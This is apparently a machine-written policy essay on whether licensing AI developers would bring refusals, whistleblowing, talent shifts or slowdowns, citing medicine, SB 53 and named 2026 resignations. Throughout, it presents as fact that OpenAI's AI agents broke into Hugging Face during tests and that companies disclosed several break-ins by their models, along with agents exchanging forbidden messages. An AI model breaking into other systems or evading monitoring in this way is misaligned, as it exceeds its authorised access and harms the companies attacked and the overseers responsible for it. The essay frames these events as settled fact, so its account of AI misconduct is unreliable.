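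The signers were also a small minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints Andrew Trask's count from the first day. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. The combined figure was about 4%, far below the 97.5% in the example above. These percentages are based on rough LinkedIn totals that presumably include non-developers such as salespeople and lawyers, and many employees who did not sign may share the concern. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate, which matters more if few others have their skills.

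The signers also did not agree on what they would refuse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. One of Gao's colleagues signed but opposed any stop. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Such disagreements would have to be settled before a professional code could require 2,000 people to turn down the same project.

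The letter supports one part of the argument for licensing quite well. Many of these people apparently want to act together and think they cannot act alone, which is the dilemma Strümke and colleagues describe. The profession Sharma proposes would give them a permanent organization for agreeing on limits and sharing information across companies. But the signers asked for an international effort, and an American license would not bind developers in China. Sharma told Gosier that she does not expect the United States to slow down unless competing countries agree to do the same.

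### When a company stops by itself

OpenAI held back in the summer of 2026, although no license required it to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. Altman later said on a podcast that AI development might need to be paced so that society had time to protect itself against new capabilities.

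A chief executive can order a pause, but an engineer who wants one has to persuade or defy a manager. If Altman had wanted to keep training, a license might have given worried engineers a stronger reason to object. The license would have helped most if their professional code had required a pause after a serious breach, because they could then have told their managers that no license holder was allowed to continue.

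The pause also came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Someone would have had to stop the tests earlier to prevent the break-in, but the staff who responded to the warning in June advised that there was no need. Like the engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways, they apparently saw no reason to refuse the work.

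## Would licensing bring more warnings from inside AI companies?

A license could make developers more likely to report a danger they have recognized, because it could require them to do so and give them an expert board to tell. It would help less with dangers that nobody recognizes, or that executives know about and accept. A whistleblower law could provide most of the same protection without licensing anyone. The case for a license therefore depends mainly on whether a duty to report would get people who would otherwise stay quiet to speak up.

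Stopping a project by refusing to work on it may require nearly everyone with the right skills, but a single whistleblower can report it. Suppose 50 developers know about a danger and each has a 4% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. A duty to report that doubled each person's chance to 8% would raise this to 98%. If only five people knew, the same duty would raise the chance from 18% to 34%, so it would make more difference for work that a company keeps within a small group. Real developers don't decide independently, however, because they have the same employer and similar fears, and each may assume that somebody else will report the problem.

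### From noticing a danger to getting action

To give a warning, a worker has to notice the danger, recognize it as something to report, and know whom to tell. Reporting is also risky, so the worker needs to expect some protection from the employer and some action on the report.

| Step | What a license could add | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Training in what to look for | Dangers that nobody knows how to detect |
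| Recognizing it as reportable | Written rules on what to report | Cases that call for judgment |
| Knowing whom to tell | A board that takes reports | Little, if developers know about the board |
| Expecting protection | A duty that overrides confidentiality agreements | Retaliation that is hard to prove |
| Expecting action | Experts who understand the report | The power to stop a company |

The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the tests in June did not get past the second step. They would have needed a rule that named the warning signs. A general duty to report serious dangers would not have helped them, since they didn't think this one was serious.

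Other employees apparently did see a problem. The New York Times reported in September that some staff had told OpenAI's executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely (as described in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The executives dismissed these concerns to avoid delaying releases. Those employees had done everything that was up to them. An outside board looks most useful in a case like this, because employees could turn to it after their managers had ignored them.

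The board would still need some way to act on a report. Licensing boards discipline individuals, and most have no authority over how a company runs its tests. An AI board could warn the license holders in charge that they were risking their careers, or pass the report to an agency with power over the company. The board would also have to act quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came only two weeks after OpenAI's June alert, while the Tennessee boards that Allensworth watched let some cases wait for a year or more.

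A licensing board of AI engineers would understand the warnings it received, but a government could hire such engineers without licensing anyone. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, recommends a hotline or a designated government office, ideally in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security.

### What doctors do about impaired colleagues

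Medicine's ethical standards direct doctors to protect patients from colleagues who are unfit to practice, for instance because of addiction. DesRoches and colleagues surveyed American physicians about this duty in a study published in JAMA in 2010. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, an article on addiction among health workers, 17% of respondents knew of an impaired colleague, and almost a third of those had not reported that colleague to the relevant authorities. More than a third of all respondents did not agree that physicians should report impaired colleagues.

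Few serious dangers at AI companies would stay secret for long if two-thirds of the developers who knew of one reported it, but the comparison with doctors probably makes licensing look better than it is. A developer who reports a reckless training run accuses their employer and perhaps their whole team, while a doctor who reports an addicted colleague accuses one person of something most of the profession condemns, and the hospital may be glad to know. The survey also relied on doctors' own accounts and had no comparison group without a professional duty to report, so we can't tell how many would have reported anyway.

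Some doctors gave fear of retribution as a reason not to report. Others expected that nothing would happen or that the punishment would be excessive, or thought that somebody else would or should report. A license could counter the last reason by making each holder personally responsible for reporting, which would make it riskier to rely on a colleague. But it could increase the worry about excessive punishment, because a developer may hesitate to report a friend who could lose a career. This is another reason for a board to keep penalties for small breaches light.

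*The opioid‐impaired provider* suggests that the gap between what doctors know and what they do may come from a "hidden curriculum", the attitudes trainees absorb from senior colleagues. A medical student may learn in class to treat addicted patients with empathy, then hear a supervisor disparage them on the ward. An AI developer could similarly study for an exam on the duty to report, then join a team where nobody has ever reported anything.

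Sharma hopes that professionalization would also change the culture, and evidence from medicine offers weak support for this. *Measuring Professionalism in Medicine and Nursing*, a survey in several European countries, found that doctors and nurses who were more committed to professional attitudes were more likely to take part in activities such as reviewing medical records. The survey did not establish that the attitudes caused the behavior, and reviewing records takes less courage than reporting an employer.

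A reporting duty also has to specify what people must report. Some states require physicians to report patients whose health makes them dangerous drivers. *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians*, a review of these rules in all 50 states, notes that physicians may not know which conditions to report or whether their own state requires it.

A reporting rule that is too vague can cover almost everyone. Lawson and Boyd (2018), in *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?*, took 25 descriptions of possible impairment from the websites of programs for troubled doctors and presented them to 199 people in ordinary full-time jobs. Even among the half who got a narrowly worded version of the questions, 70.9% endorsed at least one description. A rule that AI developers must report "unsafe practices" might have the same fault.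 Colleagues could report nearly anyone, and the board would have to search the reports for the few that mattered.

### Reasons to avoid finding out

People who must report what they know have a reason to avoid learning about problems. The survey by DesRoches and colleagues could not detect such avoidance, because doctors who had avoided learning about a colleague's addiction would have said they knew of no impaired colleague.

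A duty to report could lead people to hide problems, as the rules on unfit drivers suggest. Physicians fear that reporting a patient will damage the relationship, and a patient who expects to lose a driver's license might stop mentioning blackouts. AI developers could likewise withhold a worrying result from a licensed colleague, or decide not to run a test whose result they might have to report. A manager could restrict who sees test records, or have AI agents read them because agents have no professional duty.

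Fear of scrutiny may also put people off difficult work. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of physicians about a process that hospitals use to review doctors' competence. Most questions drew about 120 responses, and 57% of respondents reported avoiding complex cases. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, so the true figure could be much lower. People who build AI might similarly avoid the most dangerous tests, which somebody competent needs to run.

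A duty to report can also discourage late reports. Suppose an engineer sees AI agents exchanging forbidden messages in May and says nothing. By June the messages look alarming, but the engineer now has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting them would reveal the earlier violation and risk a penalty. A board could deal with this by treating late reports leniently. Requiring companies to send certain alerts to the board automatically would help even more, because no individual would have to decide whether to report them.

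### Contracts that keep people quiet

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a broad agreement or lose equity they had already earned. LawAI says the agreement would have barred them from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI.

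Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, their letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI apologized for its exit terms and promised to remove them from future contracts. It says it has since corrected the other agreements.

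A licensing law could state that a professional's duty to report overrides any confidentiality agreement. This would help only if developers knew about it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage people from reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Anyone who studied for a license would learn that a clause barring such reports was void.

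A legislature could also forbid companies from writing the clause. The SEC already bans agreements that would stop people from reporting to it, and in one 2024 case the penalty was $18 million. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. They point out that a law that only cancels the agreement afterwards doesn't help a researcher who fears a lawsuit and is still deciding whether to speak.

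Trade secrets are a harder problem. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. California's main whistleblower statute also protects only reports of violations. LawAI gives the example of an employee who tests a model and finds that a user could, with a little effort, get it to help make a biological weapon. If the company can legally release the model, the California statute doesn't protect the employee for telling the government.

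Licensing could narrow that gap indirectly. If a state board's binding rules prohibited engineers from approving such a model, anyone who approved it would break the law, and existing statutes would probably protect a colleague who reported them. Legally binding safety rules for companies would have the same effect without licensing.

The override would need limits. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could steal its competitors' secrets by hiring their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others copy it. Sharma wants licensed engineers to share information with professionals outside their companies so they can identify risks together. Her plan would have to specify what they could share and with whom. Confidential reports to a board would avoid most of these problems.

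### What the law protects now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes whistleblower protections for employees at AI companies who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. An earlier version also covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

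Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53, or activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons such as biological ones, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it.

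These employees can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The largest companies must also let them report anonymously within the company. Those companies must send the employee monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it.

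An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a winning employee's legal fees. Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law does not specify back pay or damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements. She also thinks that the high threshold for harm may discourage employees from coming forward.

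The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about weak oversight might not have met this threshold, because a poorly monitored test doesn't necessarily look like a threat to 50 lives. They would have had a better claim to protection if they had believed that OpenAI was breaking the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. If there are very few, supporters of a duty to report will have a stronger argument that protecting employees who report is not enough. But a low number could also mean that employees saw little to report.

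There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The proposed protections set no minimum number of deaths. They would cover people who reveal a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's bill would require employees to complain first to the Department of Labor and would let them take the case to a federal jury after 180 days.

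Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal but want it to cover unpaid outside testers, who can lose access to a model if they find something inconvenient. They also want it to state that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation. In the European Union, the AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, so protection depends largely on whether the reported danger also involves breaking a rule.

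### Would a license have changed two resignations?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

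The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A license would probably have added little to this warning. Coxon was willing to speak and reached a very large audience, while a report to a board might have stayed confidential. His complaint was about a race between companies, and a board could not discipline an engineer for that. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Coxon may have influenced him, but the several break-ins by their models that AI companies disclosed that month may have too.

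The license might have mattered more before Coxon left. A duty to report could have required him to tell a board about particular experiments or missing precautions, if he knew of any, while he could still see what happened next. SB 53 might not have protected him, because his job was pre-training, not managing the risk of incidents. The law could protect people like him without licensing them if it defined covered employees more broadly.

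David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned that autumn. He set out his concerns in The Atlantic on October 3, and Simon (2026) later interviewed him about them for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

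Robinson would have had a better chance of protection under SB 53, because his work was closer to assessing risk. A license might also have given him more influence inside the company. If the law had made him personally responsible for the accuracy of each safety report, he could have told executives that he would lose his license for signing a misleading one.

But The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says that Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. A board could punish an engineer for a false report, but it would struggle to hold any individual responsible for a company's culture. If he is right, a new duty would also have to compete with the habits employees pick up from their colleagues, as professional duties do in medicine.

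### Protection without a license

A legislature can ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements and set up an office for reports without examining or licensing anyone. It can also protect people a license wouldn't cover, such as office staff who overhear something. LawAI notes that an Illinois statute already protects any employee who discloses, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

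A license could even make whistleblowing more dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company accused them of sharing material with an outside AI safety organization (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, 2026). SB 53 does not list such organizations among those that can receive protected reports.

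If the three had held licenses, OpenAI could also have reported them to the board for breach of confidence, and they might have lost the right to work for the company's competitors. A fair board might have protected them if the material revealed a serious danger and the board's rules allowed engineers to consult outside experts. A board influenced by AI companies would be much less likely to protect them.

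Some doctors say their colleagues already misuse professional review in this way. In the survey about hospital reviews, 62% said hospitals applied the process inconsistently, and only 28% said they always learned when someone had filed a report. One respondent wrote that the chair targeted enemies, and another that nobody reported the doctors who brought in the most money. The survey was too small and possibly too self-selected to show how common this is. Still, an AI company could have similar reasons to report a troublesome safety researcher and overlook its best engineer. Anonymous reporting would protect people with grudges as well as honest whistleblowers, so the board would need to check the evidence before it acted.

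Supporters of licensing can reply that whistleblower protection allows developers to report but doesn't require them to, as a duty would. A developer who must report can tell angry colleagues that they had no choice. They would also risk losing their license if they kept quiet. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a report would cost them $1 million in equity, an expected loss of $300,000. If losing their license would cost $7 million, as in the earlier example, keeping quiet has the larger expected loss once the chance of losing the license for it exceeds about 4%. A whistleblower law that cut the chance of losing the equity to 10% would lower this threshold to about 1.4%, so protection and a duty would work best together.

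Even a 1.4% chance of punishment requires someone to discover who knew about the danger. After an accident, investigators could learn this from messages and test records. They would rarely look if nothing had gone wrong, so a board would have to inspect some companies at random to catch people who kept quiet.

A legislature could also require people in certain jobs to report, and fine those who don't, without licensing anyone. A fine would usually be a weaker threat than losing a career, but workers would not have to pass an exam, and employers could not threaten their licenses. California could apply such a duty to the employees whom SB 53 already protects.

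## How would licensing change who builds AI, and where?

A license would influence who joins AI companies, how easily they can leave, and which country they work in, whereas a duty to report affects people who already work there. Licensing reduces the number of newcomers in ordinary occupations, but frontier AI pays so well that fees and exams would probably put off few applicants. The greater worries are that degree requirements could exclude useful people and that some of the work could move to countries without a license. People who want AI to be safer disagree about whether cautious researchers should work at frontier companies, so even a license that attracted such researchers might not reduce the risk.

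### Fees, degrees and the number of newcomers

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, matched state licensing rules to survey data on American workers from 2015 to 2022. Licensing reduced a worker's probability of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, which implies a fall from about 9% to about 7%. It had no significant effect on the probability of leaving. Fees and minimum requirements for education and age caused most of the drop in entry.

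Licensing fees would hardly affect who works in frontier AI. Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, according to a reader's comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). At that salary, a $1,000 exam fee would be about half a day's pay.

A degree requirement is different, because someone without the degree can't take the job at any salary. Carlsmith's career shows how this could go wrong. He studied philosophy in graduate school and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the specification for how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He also thinks he worries much more than his typical colleague about AI escaping human control. If that work required a license, and getting one required a computer science degree, he would have to retrain or work under someone else's supervision.

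A company with 1,000 suitable applicants for 100 jobs could lose 24% of the applicants and still have 760 to choose from. But some jobs attract few suitable people. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), lists safety research, information security and the design of safety policies among the roles that can be very hard to fill. A licensing requirement that worsened those shortages could increase the risk of a catastrophe even if it kept out some incompetent engineers.

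The entry rules would also take time to have much effect, since legislators would probably exempt people already in the field. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, expects AI agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). If he is right, most of the people who will build them probably already work at AI companies.

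How entry rules affect risk therefore depends mostly on which jobs need a license and which qualifications the board accepts. A test of security knowledge open to anyone might reduce risk slightly, while a list of approved degrees could increase it by keeping out people like Carlsmith. Some people who failed to qualify would continue similar work in open-source projects or research labs, which Sharma's license would exempt, so the board could not regulate the risk from their work. Losing workers might also slow AI development, which could reduce risk separately.

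### Moving between American states

Licensed workers in the United States often need a new license when they move to another state. In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, Johnson and Kleiner (2017) studied 22 licensed occupations and found that people in occupations with state-specific exams moved between states 36% less often than people in other occupations. This could be because people who dislike moving choose such jobs, so the researchers used data on people who had moved a long distance to correct for it.

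Occupations with national exams showed no sign of reduced migration. Johnson and Kleiner report that lawyers also moved more once states adopted reciprocity agreements, which make it easier to get licensed again.

Licensing has a modest effect on migration in absolute terms. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Johnson and Kleiner estimate that licensing reduces overall migration by about 20%. About 1.5% of people moved between states each year by 2010, so a 20% reduction would mean roughly 12 movers per 1,000 people instead of 15. In the published version of the study, Johnson and Kleiner conclude that licensing explains only a small part of the decline in migration in recent decades.

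A single federal license with a national exam, as Sharma prefers, would avoid most of this problem. The catastrophic risk from a model also doesn't depend much on whether its developers live in San Francisco or Seattle. Separate state licenses would matter more if only some states required them, because a company could move the work that requires a license, along with its risk, to a state without the requirement.

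### Would engineers leave the largest companies?

Sharma argues that licensing engineers would loosen large technology companies' hold on AI talent, because engineers would own their licenses and could take them to a new employer or show them to investors when starting a company. She argues that licensing companies or models would instead concentrate talent at large firms.

Her comparison with company licenses is reasonable, but she is less convincing about how a personal license would improve on the current situation. An engineer can already leave OpenAI and start a rival without anyone's permission. The license would only add a credential, and investors can instead judge founders by what they have built. It wouldn't provide the hundreds of millions of dollars that a new frontier developer also needs, mostly for computing power.

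Engineers have financial reasons to stay, too. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies often reward people for staying longer, at least in the first few years, and that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, though he recognized that they could bias his judgment about what was best for the world. A portable license would not make those shares easier to give up.

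Licensing might even help the largest employers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, cites research finding that strict licensing reduces the number of new firms and the sales of self-employed people's businesses. Those studies concern ordinary businesses, but licensing could have a similar effect in AI. Suppose every large training run needs a license holder's approval. If a startup's only license holder resigned, it would have to stop its large runs until it found another, while a company with 300 could carry on after losing one. Large companies could also afford to give staff time off to study.

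More competition might not reduce catastrophic risk. Sharma wants it because she distrusts the biggest companies, and she hopes engineers will share research so that the market depends less on a few companies. She compares this to plant breeders who shared seeds freely to challenge the large seed companies. But Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. More companies also means more chances for something to go wrong. If each frontier developer independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with five developers and 18% with ten.

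A portable license would improve safety more if it helped engineers move from careless companies to careful ones of similar size. Engineers can already make that move, so the benefit would depend on whether licensing gave them new information, such as which companies' staff had complained to the board.

### Crossing a national border

An American license would work much like a state-specific exam for someone arriving from abroad. A researcher in Toronto who wanted to join a frontier company in San Francisco would have to pass the exam as well as get a visa. The United States could recognize foreign licenses, and the experience of lawyers suggests this would help, but at first there would be few if any to recognize. Recognition would also need care, because developers could avoid a demanding American exam by qualifying in a country with an easy one.

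An American license would probably discourage AI developers from coming to the United States more than from leaving it. A lawyer who moves from Ohio to Texas may have to qualify again, which discourages departures as well as arrivals. But an AI developer who moves to a country without a license can start work there without qualifying again.

This could matter a lot if frontier companies depend heavily on recruits from abroad, though high American salaries would still attract many of them. Companies might also move, as Jobber threatened to do in Alberta, but a frontier developer would have to find computing power elsewhere. An individual who moves takes the knowledge of how to train a model, but not the tens of thousands of chips needed to do it.

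With remote work, a company could try to avoid the license without moving, by hiring people in other countries. Whether that worked would depend on how the law defined the licensed work.

| The law requires a license if | Engineer in London training a model for an American company on chips in Texas | Engineer in London training a model for a British company on chips in London |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer is in the United States | No license needed | No license needed |
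| The employer is American | License needed | No license needed |
| The chips are in the United States | License needed | No license needed |

A law based on where the engineer works would give companies a reason to hire abroad, and unlicensed people would train the same model on the same chips. Either of the other rules would prevent this. None of the three would cover the British company, so the effect of relocation on risk would depend partly on what other governments required.

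The effect on risk would also depend on where researchers went. If a researcher left a careful American company for a careless foreign one, the risk would probably rise. But some foreign employers work only on safety. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build AI that reliably follows human safety instructions, and Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to that work in 2026 (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). A researcher who joined LawZero because an American license was too much trouble might well do more good.

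### Would a license keep out reckless people?

A licensing board would have few ways to measure caution in advance, so licensing may not select for it as supporters might hope. Svorny's point that medical exams can't screen out future cheats applies here too. The Boston Fed paper points out that the ability to pay a licensing fee may be little indication of whether a worker will provide a safe service. A degree is better evidence of skill, but it doesn't help much in predicting what someone will do when a deadline conflicts with a safety test.

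A board could check an applicant's record for problems such as misconduct at an AI company. This would not help it judge new graduates, and it would help with experienced applicants only if their former employers had reported them. The board could also remove reckless people after they broke the rules, though the boards that Allensworth watched in Tennessee were slow to do even that. In its first years, an AI license would probably exclude people without formal credentials much more effectively than dangerous people.

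Personal liability could even drive cautious people away. Suppose a frontier job pays $250,000 a year more than the alternative, but a serious accident would cost the engineer $5 million in damages. An engineer who thinks there is a 6% chance of such an accident each year expects to lose $300,000, and turns the job down. Another engineer, who thinks the danger is exaggerated and puts the chance at 0.1%, expects to lose only $5,000 and takes the job, so the company ends up with the person who worries less. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would remove most of this effect as long as the insurance covered large claims.

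Professional standing might attract cautious people by giving them some power to object. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. A license would ease the worry about replacements a little, because the same rules would bind whoever took the job. It would do less about the worry of taking part in harm, since a researcher could follow every rule and still help a company race toward a technology that nobody can control.

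### Bengio's appeal to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published a letter to AI researchers, including those he had trained. He asked them to consider whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink", and urged those who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies.

Bengio draws partly on his own experience. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue his life's work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. He changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. He suspects that people at frontier companies may be making the same mistake.

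He mainly argues that safety staff inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, and that their efforts sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The week before, he had briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his, but he thinks their companies' actions don't match their words. He also rejects the argument that a company must build advanced AI before China or a less moral competitor does, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely. He doesn't expect governments to regulate the companies in time, so he sees little point in waiting for that.

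Bengio has a stake in the answer because, as he acknowledges, LawZero needs researchers. But he also concedes the strongest point on the other side, that employees at frontier companies have access to far more information and resources than anyone outside.

If Bengio is right, a license that made frontier work more attractive to cautious people could be harmful. It would bring more talent to the companies he wants such people to leave, and it might reassure the public that responsible professionals were in charge.

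### The case for staying

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he agrees with much of Bengio's diagnosis. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people. He would support a global ban on building it until researchers understood how to do so safely.

Carlsmith reasons that the choice should depend on what his own work adds, even if the company as a whole does harm. Frontier companies can do some useful things more easily than outsiders, such as studying dangerous behavior in the newest models and showing the results to governments. This evidence could also help bring about the kind of slowdown Bengio wants. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

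He worries that working at a company may change his views, restrict what he says in public, or suggest that he endorses everything the company does. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. Before joining, he got the company to agree that he could publish freely about AI unless he was writing specifically about his work there. Probably few employees could negotiate such terms alone. A professional code could give every license holder a similar right, and a professional association would keep them in touch with people who don't share their employer's views.

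Employees have also had some influence from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led it to make clarifications and commitments. The same guide gives examples of people who did useful work after leaving, such as Jade Leung, OpenAI's former head of governance, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

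A resignation can be more effective when colleagues who share the concern stay at the company. Jacob Coxon was not the first researcher to leave an AI company with a warning, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. If everyone who shared those fears had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed them.

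Benton took a course between the two positions, leaving Anthropic to join METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Benton argues that the public won't support limits on AI while it can't see what happens inside the companies. An outside evaluator can help the public see, but it still needs the companies to give it access. If licensing covered model testing, METR's staff would also need licenses, and a slow or expensive process could weaken one of the few independent checks on the industry.

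### Which jobs cautious people would take

Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of work a person would do. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at frontier companies mainly speed up the development of more powerful AI, and that training larger models on more data probably speeds it up most. It considers some safety and security jobs among the most useful available, even at a company that increases the risk overall. But even safety research can have mixed effects. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control, but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field.

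80,000 Hours considers "someone else would do it anyway" a weak argument for taking a harmful job. Companies usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent. By the same reasoning, a cautious engineer who took a job training larger models might speed up the race more than their caution reduced the danger. A cautious security engineer who stopped a thief from copying a model would be more likely to reduce the risk.

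A general license for AI developers would give both engineers the same professional standing, so it could attract cautious people to either kind of work. A license or certificate only for safety and security staff would be better targeted. It would help most if holders had authority to delay a training run or a launch, since Bengio's main complaint is that safety staff can't slow their companies down. Without that authority, it might only help frontier companies recruit people who would have done more good at LawZero or METR.

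## Would licensing slow AI development?

Licensing would probably slow frontier AI development by a few percent at most if the law let current developers keep their jobs and required little of them afterward. The slowdown could be much larger if license holders had to supervise everything AI agents do, because agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies and can produce more than people have time to check. Even a large slowdown would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely, since rivals could use the time to catch up.

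### Exams, recruits and safety checks

A developer who spent four weeks preparing for a licensing exam would lose a twelfth of one 48-week working year and then return to their old pace. But if a new board took six months to mark the first exam, and nobody could do licensed work before passing, a frontier company might have to stop most of its research until the results arrived.

Legislators would probably avoid this by grandfathering people already in the field, so the company would keep its existing workforce. Newcomers would still have to qualify, but they could start working under a license holder's supervision, as the NCEES draft allows unlicensed engineers to do.

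A license could still gradually leave companies with fewer developers than they would otherwise have, by keeping newcomers out. A company with 1,000 developers that loses 100 and hires 300 each year would have 1,200 after one year and 1,600 after three. If a license cut hiring by 24%, the average effect on entry that *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* found across American occupations, the company would have 1,128 developers after one year (6% fewer) and 1,384 after three (about 14% fewer). The shortfall would probably be smaller at a real frontier company, which turns away many able applicants and could hire some of them instead. The three-year shortfall would also come too late to matter much if Joe Benton is right that AI smarter than any person could exist within a couple of years.

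Required safety steps slow work for as long as the rule lasts, even for grandfathered developers, who still have to switch on the monitor, keep the log and wait for sign-off. Some of these steps might save time overall. For example, OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, and a rule that had stopped the tests in June might have made the pause unnecessary.

### A simple model of research output

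A smaller workforce doesn't slow research in proportion, because research also needs computers. One simple way to represent this is

research output = *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5,

where *L* is the amount of labor and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the output, while doubling only one raises it by about 41%. The exponents are an assumption, chosen to give labor and computing power equal weight.

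If a license cut labor by 20% and computing power stayed the same, output would fall by about 11%, to 0.8^0.5 of its old level. Output would fall by less than labor because each remaining researcher would have more computing power. With an exponent of 0.25 for labor and 0.75 for computing power, the loss would be about 5%.

AI agents also do some of the labor. Suppose that people supply 20 units of labor and agents supply 80, and that either can do any task. A 20% cut in people then removes 4 of the 100 units, so output falls by only about 2%, to 0.96^0.5 of its earlier level.

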